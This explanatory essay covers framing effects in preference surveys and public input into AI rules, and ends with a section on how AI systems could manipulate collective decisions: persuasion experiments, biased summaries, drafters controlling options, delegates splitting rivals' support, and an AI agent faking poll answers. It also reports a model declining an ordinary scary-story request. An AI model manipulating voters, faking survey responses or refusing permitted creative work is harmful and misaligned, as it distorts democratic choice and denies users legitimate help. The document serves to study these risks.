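Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who, after judging 13 accidents, could set a slider for each factor. The midpoint meant equal treatment, and no wording made it sound kind or cruel. Equal treatment was the most common setting for sex, fitness and status, but most people still favoured the young. Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on their earlier choices, which may have influenced where they left it, but the pattern was similar among people who had moved that slider.

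The preference for people of high status therefore seems to come from the forced choice, and Awad and colleagues accept that people would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it. It is harder to tell whether the preference for the young has the same cause, because about 80 per cent of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted equal treatment, while responses on the sliders favoured the young.

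Paulo and Bigman argue in a later paper that even "equally" is ambiguous, and they recommend asking about impartiality instead. A car that must hit either one person or five could treat them equally by tossing a coin, or by counting each life the same and saving the five.

### How public votes become rules for a chatbot

Chatbot developers use people's judgements in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, an AI model compares the replies by following a written list of principles called a constitution.

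Anthropic normally wrote these principles itself, but in 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to get them from the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report that 1,002 Americans took part through Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation.

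Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. It scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share agreeing in one group by the estimated share agreeing in the other. A statement with 90 per cent support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 95 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in the other scores 0.57. Statements needed at least 0.723 to enter the public constitution, so one equally popular in both groups needed just over 85 per cent support in each. The researchers set this threshold so that the constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

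The researchers' wording could have affected the result at several points:

- **Seed statements.** The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own principles. Huang and colleagues think these made little difference among 275. Yet at least nine of the 21 reappear in the final constitution, either merged with others or almost word for word. They may have survived because they were popular anyway, but only a second group with different seeds could show this.
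- **Moderation.** The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do so. This is agenda control, however sensible the reason, since nobody could then vote for it.
- **Merging.** Three statements asking for kindness and various other virtues became "The AI should be kind, honest, objective and helpful". No participant had voted on that bundle. "The ai should not hurt humans" disappeared into a rule against encouraging users to hurt themselves or others, although a separate rule still covered harm by the AI.
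- **Translation.** Training needed instructions for choosing between replies, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A participant might have wanted only basic politeness, but the instruction always prefers the more respectful of two polite replies.

Translating an idea into a principle can also change what it is about. One of the final principles was "Choose the response that is least scary." Whoever proposed the idea may have been worried about menacing machines, but when the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution told one.

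Phrasing a principle positively or negatively may matter too, as it did with "forbid" and "allow". Over half of the public principles encourage something good, such as friendliness, while Anthropic's focus more on avoiding bad behaviour. The public model was also more likely to reframe a contentious subject positively where the other declined to engage. The two models differed only in their constitutions, so the principles probably caused this difference in responses. But the constitutions differed in ideas as well as phrasing, and Huang and colleagues did not test the same idea in positive and negative forms.

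### Two popular values in conflict

Under the public constitution, the model should choose the reply that "most respects human autonomy" and also the one least likely to harm the user. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between such principles. Two statements did set priorities, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, but neither won agreement across the groups. Selecting statements for consensus tends to favour those that mention no trade-off, which may partly explain why participants seemed to agree so much.

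Suppose 100 people vote on two statements, "The AI should respect the user's choices" and "The AI should protect users from harm". They then consider two cases. In the first, an experienced climber asks for help planning a risky solo climb. In the second, someone with a heart condition asks for help stopping their medicine without telling a doctor. The table shows how many people agree with each statement and how many would want the AI to help in each case.

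| Voters | Number | Agree with "respect" | Agree with "protect" | Help the climber | Help the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually defer to the user | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Depends on the danger | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Usually protect the user | 25 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 90 | 75 | 30 |

Each statement gets 90 per cent support. Without anyone changing their mind or contradicting themselves, a researcher will find that people put choice above protection by 75 to 25 if the survey asks only about the climber, and protection above choice by 70 to 30 if it asks only about the patient.

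Using many cases doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to choose the mixture. If a share p of the cases resemble the climber's and the rest resemble the patient's, average support for helping is 75p + 30(1 − p), which is above 50 when p is more than 4/9, or about 44 per cent. The person who assembles the cases can decide which value appears to win, much as R did by raising the salience weight of the airport. Both cases also force a choice between helping and refusing, though many people might prefer an AI that explains the danger first and then helps.

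### Asking about replies instead of principles

OpenAI's public consultation in 2025 asked about particular cases. According to *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour was debatable. They ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

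An AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and the company adopted some of them.

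This avoids having people vote on vague principles, but the results depend heavily on the choice of examples. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the replies, and it acknowledges that the selection shaped the feedback. The 80 per cent figure also depends on how different the four replies were, since most people will agree on the order when one reply is obviously bad. Participants did not weigh principles against one another, so they might, for example, judge a reply containing erotica without considering children's safety.

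Wording also matters when someone turns the rankings into a rule. A person who prefers one reply about a conspiracy theory may like its facts, its tone or its brevity, and each reason suggests a different rule. The written explanations help show which reason a person had, but OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals to check that it had understood their views. OpenAI also did not report testing whether other prompts or differently worded replies would have led to different changes.

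### Public input in 2026

Anthropic published a new 84-page constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, as Mor, Abend and colleagues describe in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that the document leaves decisions to Anthropic, and that its thoroughness makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in collective alignment.

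Anthropic has also asked large numbers of people about their hopes and fears for AI, in two formats. In *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude users answered an AI interviewer in their own words. A later survey gave 51,993 Americans a list of 17 hopes and asked for their top three. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), 48 per cent chose curing diseases such as cancer, while therapy and relief from loneliness came last. A fixed list makes answers easy to count, but respondents can't choose a hope that isn't on it. Comparing the two results doesn't show how the format affected the answers, because the first survey covered Claude users and the second the general public.

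Two academic projects deal more directly with how to write the rules. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which 51 people compared two algorithm-generated constitutions and said separately which they preferred personally and which they preferred for governing AI for the US population. The distinction is useful because someone who wants a blunt assistant may not want to impose one on everybody. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose labelling each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. In the example above, "respect the user's choices" could then be labelled settled in general but contested for patients who want to stop their medicine.

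### Experiments with preference data

The most direct experiment on the wording of a preference question used a simple computer game instead of chatbot replies. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people how a delivery vehicle scored points on a grid, and then showed them pairs of short paths. Some paths scored more points immediately, while others were better steps towards a distant goal. The researchers randomly assigned 27 people to one of three questions:

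- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The second question moved answers slightly towards the paths with more immediate points, and the difference was statistically significant. The third had no clear effect. Teaching people a rule for comparing paths changed their answers much more than rewording the question did, which suggests the instructions raters receive may matter more than the question's wording.

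In a follow-up with 10 people per question, the vehicle could enter tunnels that took it to a random place. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would think about where the vehicle would end up. Instead, the group shifted clearly towards judging the quality of the vehicle's decisions. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the groups were so small, and choosing between paths on a grid involves no moral disagreement.

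Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at existing data on chatbots, including a dataset in which 100 people had rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent apart from the wording, and compared the scores each person had given to the two versions.

| Difference between the two scores | Share of comparisons (%) |
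|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 70.8 |
| 16 to 30 points | 12.5 |
| More than 30 points | 16.7 |

In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request. The first request mentioned ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing reactivity, while the second mentioned maximising power output and suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater without technical knowledge could reasonably have taken the second for an engineering question, so the gap in scores may reflect the rater's understanding more than their values.

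Some of the variation has nothing to do with wording. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey with minimal changes of wording, in which about 13 per cent of participants scored equivalent requests inconsistently. This figure is only a rough guide because the survey was not a controlled experiment.

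Inconsistent raters can still affect what a model learns. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent raters had given harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Part of this link between consistency and higher scores may be automatic, since a person who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore make a model stricter without bringing it closer to what people want. To find out how much wording matters, researchers could show the same people some requests twice in identical words and others in two different wordings, then compare how much the scores change.

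## Can preferences be collected without a frame?

Asking people the same question in two wordings can show that their answers depend on the wording, but not which answer, if either, is what they really want. Frame-neutral elicitation would avoid this problem by collecting preferences in a way that gives the same result however the question is worded. Whether that is possible depends partly on what a preference is before anyone asks about it.

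### Three views of what a question measures

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic 1995) borrows from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third insists that "They ain't nothing till I call them." The first umpire represents the view that a preference, like body temperature, already exists and people report it with some error. On this view, a loaded question measures the preference badly, and researchers need a better question.

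Slovic, a psychologist, mostly sides with the third umpire. He thinks people often construct their preferences when someone asks, at least about choices that are important, complicated or unfamiliar. His main evidence is the preference reversal. In a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chips won | Chips lost otherwise |
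|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 | 5 |

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average. When the gamblers had to choose, they split about evenly between the two. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88 per cent put a higher price on the long shot, as did 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the sums of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds.

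Someone who sticks to both answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a gambler prices the long shot at 12 chips and the safer bet at 8, but prefers the safer bet. He buys the long shot for 12, swaps it for the safer bet, sells that for 8 and loses 4 chips. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested 13 objections to the finding in an attempt to discredit it, but the reversals remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The first umpire could say that practice had uncovered the gamblers' real preferences, and the third could say that it had created them. Either way, voters get very little practice of this kind.

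The political theorist Lisa Disch goes further and doubts that the public has settled wishes to measure. In *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, she cites research finding that political groups form and define their interests in response to their representatives' proposals. In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), she gives the example of unleaded petrol. Few Americans in the 1970s worried about lead in their fuel, but others raised the issue and got them to pay more for fuel without it. Her paradox is that citizens expect representatives to follow wishes that the representatives are also supposed to help form.

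On Disch's account, voters may need someone to tell them that an issue exists, whereas the gamblers Slovic studied knew which bets they were comparing. Disch accepts that some demands come from the public, such as the Occupy Wall Street slogan "We are the 99%", although she regards even that slogan as an act of representation. Each view probably fits some questions better than others. In Annenberg's survey, most people probably already had an opinion about whether the government had done enough on AI, but many may have formed one on the spot about whether Washington or the states should lead.

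### Separating the options from the frame

Economists have tools that can be used without settling this dispute. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, write a person's choice as c(A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame. A frame is anything observable that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of names on a ballot. A framing effect is a change in the choice when f changes and A stays the same. Agenda control changes A. The two preemption polls of November 2025 differed mainly in A, because TechNet offered voters a national policy and the Institute for Family Studies did not.

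Frames are not always easy to distinguish from relevant context. Salant and Rubinstein warn that some context is relevant to a choice and so should not count as a frame. A matchmaker, for example, will pick different husbands for different women because the right husband depends on the woman.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) suggest asking whether a feature would mean the same thing if somebody else made the decision for the person. If I would choose a red car over a green one, that is useful to anyone buying me a car, so colour belongs to the option. The red car's position on a list matters only to the person choosing, so it belongs to the frame. The test is less helpful with "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", since the two terms may suggest different programmes.

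### Ranking only what no frame reverses

Bernheim and Rangel then propose a cautious rule. Option x counts as better than y for a person only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any frame the analyst considers relevant. If the person chooses x under one frame and y under another, the pair stays unranked. In the disease problem, neither programme counts as better for someone whose choice depends on the description.

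These rankings never form a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice the person made.

But the rule may rank very few pairs of options. Salant and Rubinstein describe a consumer who multiplies the value of each option by the number of advertisements for it and picks the highest score. Suppose he values tea at 3 and coffee at 2. With one advertisement each, he picks tea, but a second advertisement for coffee raises its score to 4 and he switches. The rule therefore leaves the pair unranked, even though he values tea more.

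Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to leave out frames that confuse or manipulate people. But someone has to decide which frames do this, and each campaign will say its opponent's do. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* raises a different objection, that frames themselves matter for people's welfare, so an analyst cannot simply set them aside.

### Estimating preferences from one answer each

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires the same person's choices under several frames, but most surveys get one answer from each person. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much a researcher can still learn. Suppose a survey randomly gives people one of two wordings of a principle for AI systems, and the principle gets 65 per cent support under the first wording and 40 per cent under the second. Suppose also that everyone who would support the principle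 under the second wording would also support it under the first.

Anyone who supports the principle under the less favourable wording would then support it under either, and anyone who opposes it under the more favourable wording would oppose it under either. That leaves 25 per cent who switch:

| Group | First wording | Second wording | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always support | Support | Support | 40 |
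| Switch | Support | Oppose | 25 |
| Always oppose | Oppose | Oppose | 35 |

The survey shows how many people switch, but not who they are. Among the 75 per cent who answer consistently, support is 40/75, or 53 per cent. Support in the whole population could range from 40 per cent, if all the switchers really oppose the principle, to 65 per cent, if they all really support it. A majority supports the principle only if more than two in five switchers do.

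This result depends heavily on the assumption that the wording pushes everyone the same way. Some people may react against the first wording, perhaps because it sounds like advertising. In the most extreme case that fits the figures, 60 per cent support the principle only under the first wording, 35 per cent only under the second, and 5 per cent under both. True support could then be anything from 5 to 100 per cent. Most people could even prefer one option although majorities choose the other under both wordings.

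The method can also draw a useful estimate from Rugg's 1941 survey, if Hippler and Schwarz were right that people without firm views say no to both "forbid" and "allow". In that case, the people with firm views were the 46 per cent who would forbid speeches against democracy and the 21 per cent who would allow them. About 69 per cent of that group were against permitting the speeches. The remaining third of the public had no opinion, or one that depended on which verb the question used.

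### What do the switchers want?

Goldin and Reck applied their method to pension enrolment at a large American company. When new employees had to sign up, 49 per cent joined the scheme, and when the company enrolled them unless they opted out, 86 per cent participated. By the same arithmetic, the default did not affect 63 per cent of employees, and 78 per cent of that group wanted to join.

The switchers may have had different preferences from the consistent employees. Goldin and Reck estimated that 75 per cent of all employees wanted to join, assuming switchers had the same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race. The estimate fell to 69 per cent in a model where people accept the default when they have little to gain by changing it. Both figures are majorities, so the employer does not need to know which is right. For the AI principle, the range includes both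 majority support and majority opposition.

Researchers could also try to reduce the number of switchers, for instance by giving a random half of the sample more time. Suppose that with more time, support is 50 per cent under the first wording and 45 per cent under the second. The share who always support the principle then rises from 40 to 45 per cent, and the share who always oppose it rises from 35 to 50 per cent. The extra time has led 20 per cent of people to settle on an answer, and only a quarter of them support the principle. The possible range of support in the whole population narrows to between 45 and 50 per cent. This works only if the extra time makes people choose more carefully without changing what they want.

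On the first umpire's view, the remaining switchers have real preferences, so it makes sense to keep looking for them. On the third's, they may have none, and Goldin and Reck accept that the analysis would then end with the 53 per cent among consistent people. Disch's argument raises a doubt about the consistent people too, since years of campaigning may have formed their opinions. The method cannot detect this because it reveals only errors that differ between the wordings tested, and a bias common to both looks the same as a preference.

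### Better questions

Randomising the wording is easy and shows whether it affects the answers, but averaging the results does not remove the effect. Suppose half of voters always support a measure, 20 per cent always oppose it and 30 per cent follow the wording. The measure gets 80 per cent support under one wording and 50 per cent under the other. A random mixture gives 65 per cent, just short of a two-thirds majority, while support among consistent voters is 71 per cent, just above it. Goldin and Reck suggest that the consistent voters may be the best guide in such cases, though ignoring almost a third of the electorate would be hard to defend. The same difficulty could affect a public constitution for AI that requires about 85 per cent support for each principle.

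Another remedy, giving people arguments on both sides, often weakens framing effects. But a strong argument tends to beat a weak one, so whoever selects the arguments can still bias a question that looks balanced. There may be a more principled solution for simple gambles. Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, in *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, define a uniquely "transparent" way to present choices about risk and time and give a procedure for constructing it. It is hard to see an equivalent for liberty and safety, which do not come with probabilities and prices.

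Open questions avoid suggesting the researcher's options to people, but the way of asking can still affect the answer. In the casino experiment, the gamblers named their own prices, and those prices contradicted their choices.

In another experiment, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67 per cent preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the more expensive programme. Answers to open questions about politics also tend to favour whatever people have heard about lately, so the news may supply the frame instead.

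### Do deliberative polls help?

The deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is a more ambitious remedy. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, send them briefing material with competing arguments, and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. They then repeat the survey to find out what the public would think under good conditions, which may be quite different from what it thinks now. In *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical*, Fishkin (2025) argues that deliberation of this kind can reduce polarisation and deepen people's judgement.

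Deliberation might also protect a group from majority cycles. Black's theorem rules them out if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line, and deliberation could bring a group closer to this condition without making its members agree. Councillors who discuss a budget may come to see the question as how much to spend, even if they still want anything from 10 to 50 million.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) tested this by comparing participants' rankings before and after deliberative polls. Their measure is the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked on the same line. In the three-voter cycle among A, B and C, any line fits only two voters, so the measure is two-thirds. It can't be lower with three options, because at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third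 of voters, and a line with that option in the middle fits everyone else.

List and colleagues found that the measure rose after deliberation, especially on issues that had attracted little attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement about what to do did not fully explain the rise. This is evidence against the bleakest reading of Riker, since it suggests that ordinary discussion can remove some of the disorder that cycles depend on.

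A later simulation by Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy complicates the finding. According to PoliSciData's *Deliberation Challenges Received Wisdom*, it produced preferences that were single-plateaued but not necessarily single-peaked, so a person may have several tied favourites next to one another on the line. Deliberation also did not always improve the group's preferences. Simulations are weaker evidence than studies of real people, but real participants are often indifferent between options, and the theory should allow for that.

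Discussion can also distort opinions. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, list three common charges: that group members become more alike, that they drift towards the nearer extreme, and that some members dominate the rest. Organisers can check for each by comparing many small groups that discuss the same issue.

### Is the briefing material another frame?

One objection is that the organisers' booklet frames the issue just as the pollster's sentence did. The finding about single-peakedness strengthens this objection. If participants come to see an issue along one dimension, the booklet may have supplied it, and choosing the dimension is what Riker's heresthetician does. The larger effect on little-known issues could mean that participants worked out what was at stake, or that they had no frame of their own and adopted the booklet's.

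In Druckman and Nelson's experiment, discussion did not remove the framing effect in groups where everyone had read the same article. This is another reason for concern about deliberative polls, where everyone reads the same briefing.

Defenders have several good replies. Unlike the articles in that experiment, the briefing contains rival arguments, and organisers can ask people from different camps to check it. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* reports that Fishkin and his colleagues had both liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals for one deliberative poll on reforming American democracy. Participants can also question the experts and raise matters that the briefing omits. And leaving out the briefing would not avoid framing, because advertisements and party leaders have already framed the opinions that an ordinary poll measures.

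Slovic replies that if people construct their preferences anyway, researchers should help them do it well. He quotes a paper in which he, Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein argued that designers of surveys on environmental values should work "not as archaeologists" but as architects who build a "defensible expression of value". The philosopher Douglas MacLean warned that a doctor who helps patients construct their preferences about treatment may end up dominating them. Survey respondents, unlike most architects' clients, usually can't reject the plans.

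A briefing that balances existing camps can still leave out issues that matter to voters. Suppose parties L and R had jointly written a briefing on taxes before anyone mentioned the airport. Both could have approved every word, but the briefing would have left out the issue voter 2 cared about most. Likewise, the liberal and conservative political scientists may have balanced each other on left and right, but because they shared a profession, they may have overlooked the same issues.

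Organisers could test the objection by giving groups briefings built around different dimensions. One briefing on AI might focus on safety and innovation, and another on who controls the technology. If the groups still produced similar rankings, the briefing would matter less than critics fear.

### Neutral, robust or open to challenge

Testing different frames cannot establish that a result is neutral, because a neutral result would have to hold under every possible wording and briefing. Researchers can check a weaker property, robustness, which means that a result holds across a stated set of frames. The finding that most Americans want more regulation of AI is fairly robust, but majority support for the principle that drew 65 per cent under one frame and 40 per cent under another is not.

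A robust result may still come from a public that has heard only one side. Openness to challenge is a separate test of whether the people affected can see how a question was framed, object to the framing and get an alternative considered. Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, uses a similar standard. She judges representation by its "reflexivity", roughly how far it invites objections from the people represented and takes account of them.

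This lets her tolerate leaders who give people new ideas while still condemning some of what they do. In her account of the Iraq war, the American and British governments had already decided to fight when they staged a weapons search to win over the public. By that standard, even a carefully balanced deliberative poll would be manipulative if the government had already decided and was only pretending to consult.

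Openness has its own drawback, because organised groups are best placed to challenge a frame. R would certainly demand a question about the airport. But L could then answer in public, which it cannot do when a pollster chooses the wording privately.

For the AI principle, the organisers could publish both wordings and the range from 40 to 65 per cent, then invite critics to write a third wording and test it on a new sample. If that wording got 30 per cent, and again shifted everyone in the same direction, the range would become 30 to 65 per cent.

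## Can AI systems manipulate how collective choices are structured?

Organisers who publish two wordings of a question and ask critics for a third could now get all three from a chatbot. AI systems can do most of the other work in a collective decision too. At least six roles would let a system change the result without persuading anyone:

| Role | What the system must know | What it must be able to do |
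|---|---|---|
| Drafter | How people would rank the possible options | Decide which options they see |
| Question writer | Which wordings favour which answers | Choose the wording and the answers on offer |
| Summariser | What everybody submitted | Decide what readers never see |
| Agenda setter | How voters rank the options | Choose the order of the votes |
| Campaign adviser | Where voters and parties stand on many issues | Get a campaign to follow its advice |
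| Delegate | Its user's opinions, and ideally other people's | Propose options and vote |

The middle column applies to deliberate manipulation. A biased system can change a result without any of this information, for example if its summaries always leave out the same kind of speaker.

Most experiments on AI and politics have tested persuasion instead.

### Experiments on persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The average conversation moved them by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination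 of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points.

For one model, about 40 per cent of the persuasive effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Giving people many factual claims added much more, but in the most persuasive conditions nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during real election campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes their American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and the pro-Trump model moved potential Harris voters by 2.3.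 Effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large. When the researchers stopped the model from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland.

AI systems now persuade better than experts, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When limited to human length and speed, an AI system tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

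All these experiments measure rhetoric. The main outcome was usually a rating of a policy or candidate, which cannot show whether the conversation also changed how much weight participants gave an issue. Persuasion fell sharply when the models could not cite facts, which suggests that they worked mainly by changing beliefs.

Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI system outside a study. But shorter exchanges are fairly common. In an AP-NORC poll before the November 2026 midterms, 21 per cent of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

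Writing assistants can influence people who never asked for political advice. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as people without AI help to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

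Two later experiments with 2,582 people found the same kind of shift in attitudes, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The topics included the death penalty and felon voting rights. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift, and that the AI's suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did.

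This is still mostly persuasion, but it could also affect how a choice is structured. If many people use the same assistant to answer a public consultation, their submissions may lean toward its suggestions even when their own views have not changed. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that any assistant, however neutral it seems, has to choose which framings, examples or arguments to suggest.

### Drafting the options

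The best-known AI drafter is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built in 2024. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), participants write down their opinions, and the system generates many possible group statements. It then predicts how each participant would rank the statements and simulates an election using those rankings. Participants can criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that in a large British study, more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

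A drafter has a form of agenda control, but that comparison does not show whether the system used this control neutrally. Suppose the five councillors with ideal budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 million see only two drafts, for 40 and 50. Four of them prefer 40, although 30 would have beaten either draft. A drafter who wanted high spending could point to 80 per cent support without persuading anyone. Generating many statements reduces this danger if they really differ.

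Volpe criticises the aim on philosophical grounds, arguing that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández adds that the training data, the target and the method of combining opinions all reflect assumptions about what deliberation is for.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for Palomo Hernández's point. It compared ten ways of producing a single statement from the same sets of opinions, using two AI models as judges. No method was best at both representing the participants and giving policymakers something to act on, so whoever picks the method partly decides what kind of statement the group appears to have made.

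### Summaries that leave people out

Summarising provides better evidence of structuring, because researchers can compare a summary with what people said. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that the models tended to under-represent minority positions. Another AI model, trained on judgements from 3,600 people, scored the summaries. Its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), so the general pattern is more reliable than any single score.

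In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise European Parliament debates. The summaries tended to favour people who spoke early or late, and two of the smaller models left out many speakers in the middle entirely. Speakers of languages other than English fared worse, and most models covered left-of-centre parties more fully than other parties.

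Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not correct the bias from speaking order. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results reduced it, but the differences by party and language remained.

A proposal that the summary omits is off the agenda for anyone who reads only the summary. A chair who knew about the bias could also exploit it by putting allies at the beginning and end of the debate. But neither study tested whether the omissions changed a decision, and a committee that also reads the full submissions has some protection.

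### One model acting for many people

Low and colleagues' platform, Habermolt, lets AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes and can later join discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion, may propose a joint statement, and ranks all the proposals. Users can correct anything their agent has done. When Low and colleagues analysed the platform, it had 159 agents and had held 140 deliberations.

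Opinions within a discussion were more alike when agents wrote them from their notes than when they were based on a fresh interview about the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 with notes and 0.649 with interviews, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

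This suggests the agents were partly expressing the usual views of the underlying model. However, only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, and the people who gave them may have held more varied views to begin with. If the interpretation is right, a large majority of delegates could be much weaker evidence than it looks, because Condorcet's result about majorities assumes that voters make independent mistakes, and delegates running on one model may all make the same mistakes.

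Lu and colleagues assume in their calculations that the manipulator knows every voter's position. Delegates could also come closer to having that knowledge than any campaign could. On Habermolt, agents can read everyone's opinions before proposing a statement, so an agent that wanted its own proposal to win could look for wording that split the supporters of the current favourite. Low and colleagues worry that competing to win may distort what an agent says for its user, but their results do not show agents manipulating one another.

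*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) considers AI representatives that would act in people's interests even against their stated preferences. Manipulation by such representatives would be harder to detect, because acting against those preferences would no longer be a sign that something had gone wrong.

### Writing questions, ordering votes and advising campaigns

There is less direct evidence about the other three roles. The results on "forbid" and "allow" presumably hold whoever writes the question, and an AI system could learn them from published research. Ordering an agenda is simple once the voters' rankings are known, as the three-voter cycle showed.

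An AI adviser has the harder job of finding an issue that splits the other side. Computational hardness is unlikely to prevent this when the list of issues is short, but the adviser would depend on polls for most of its information about voters.

### Fake answers and fake polls

AI systems can also change a collective choice by corrupting the information that goes into it. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answered surveys as a consistent fictional person. It passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks and favoured a party or country when told to. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that 10 to 52 fake answers, at five cents each, could have changed the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 election.

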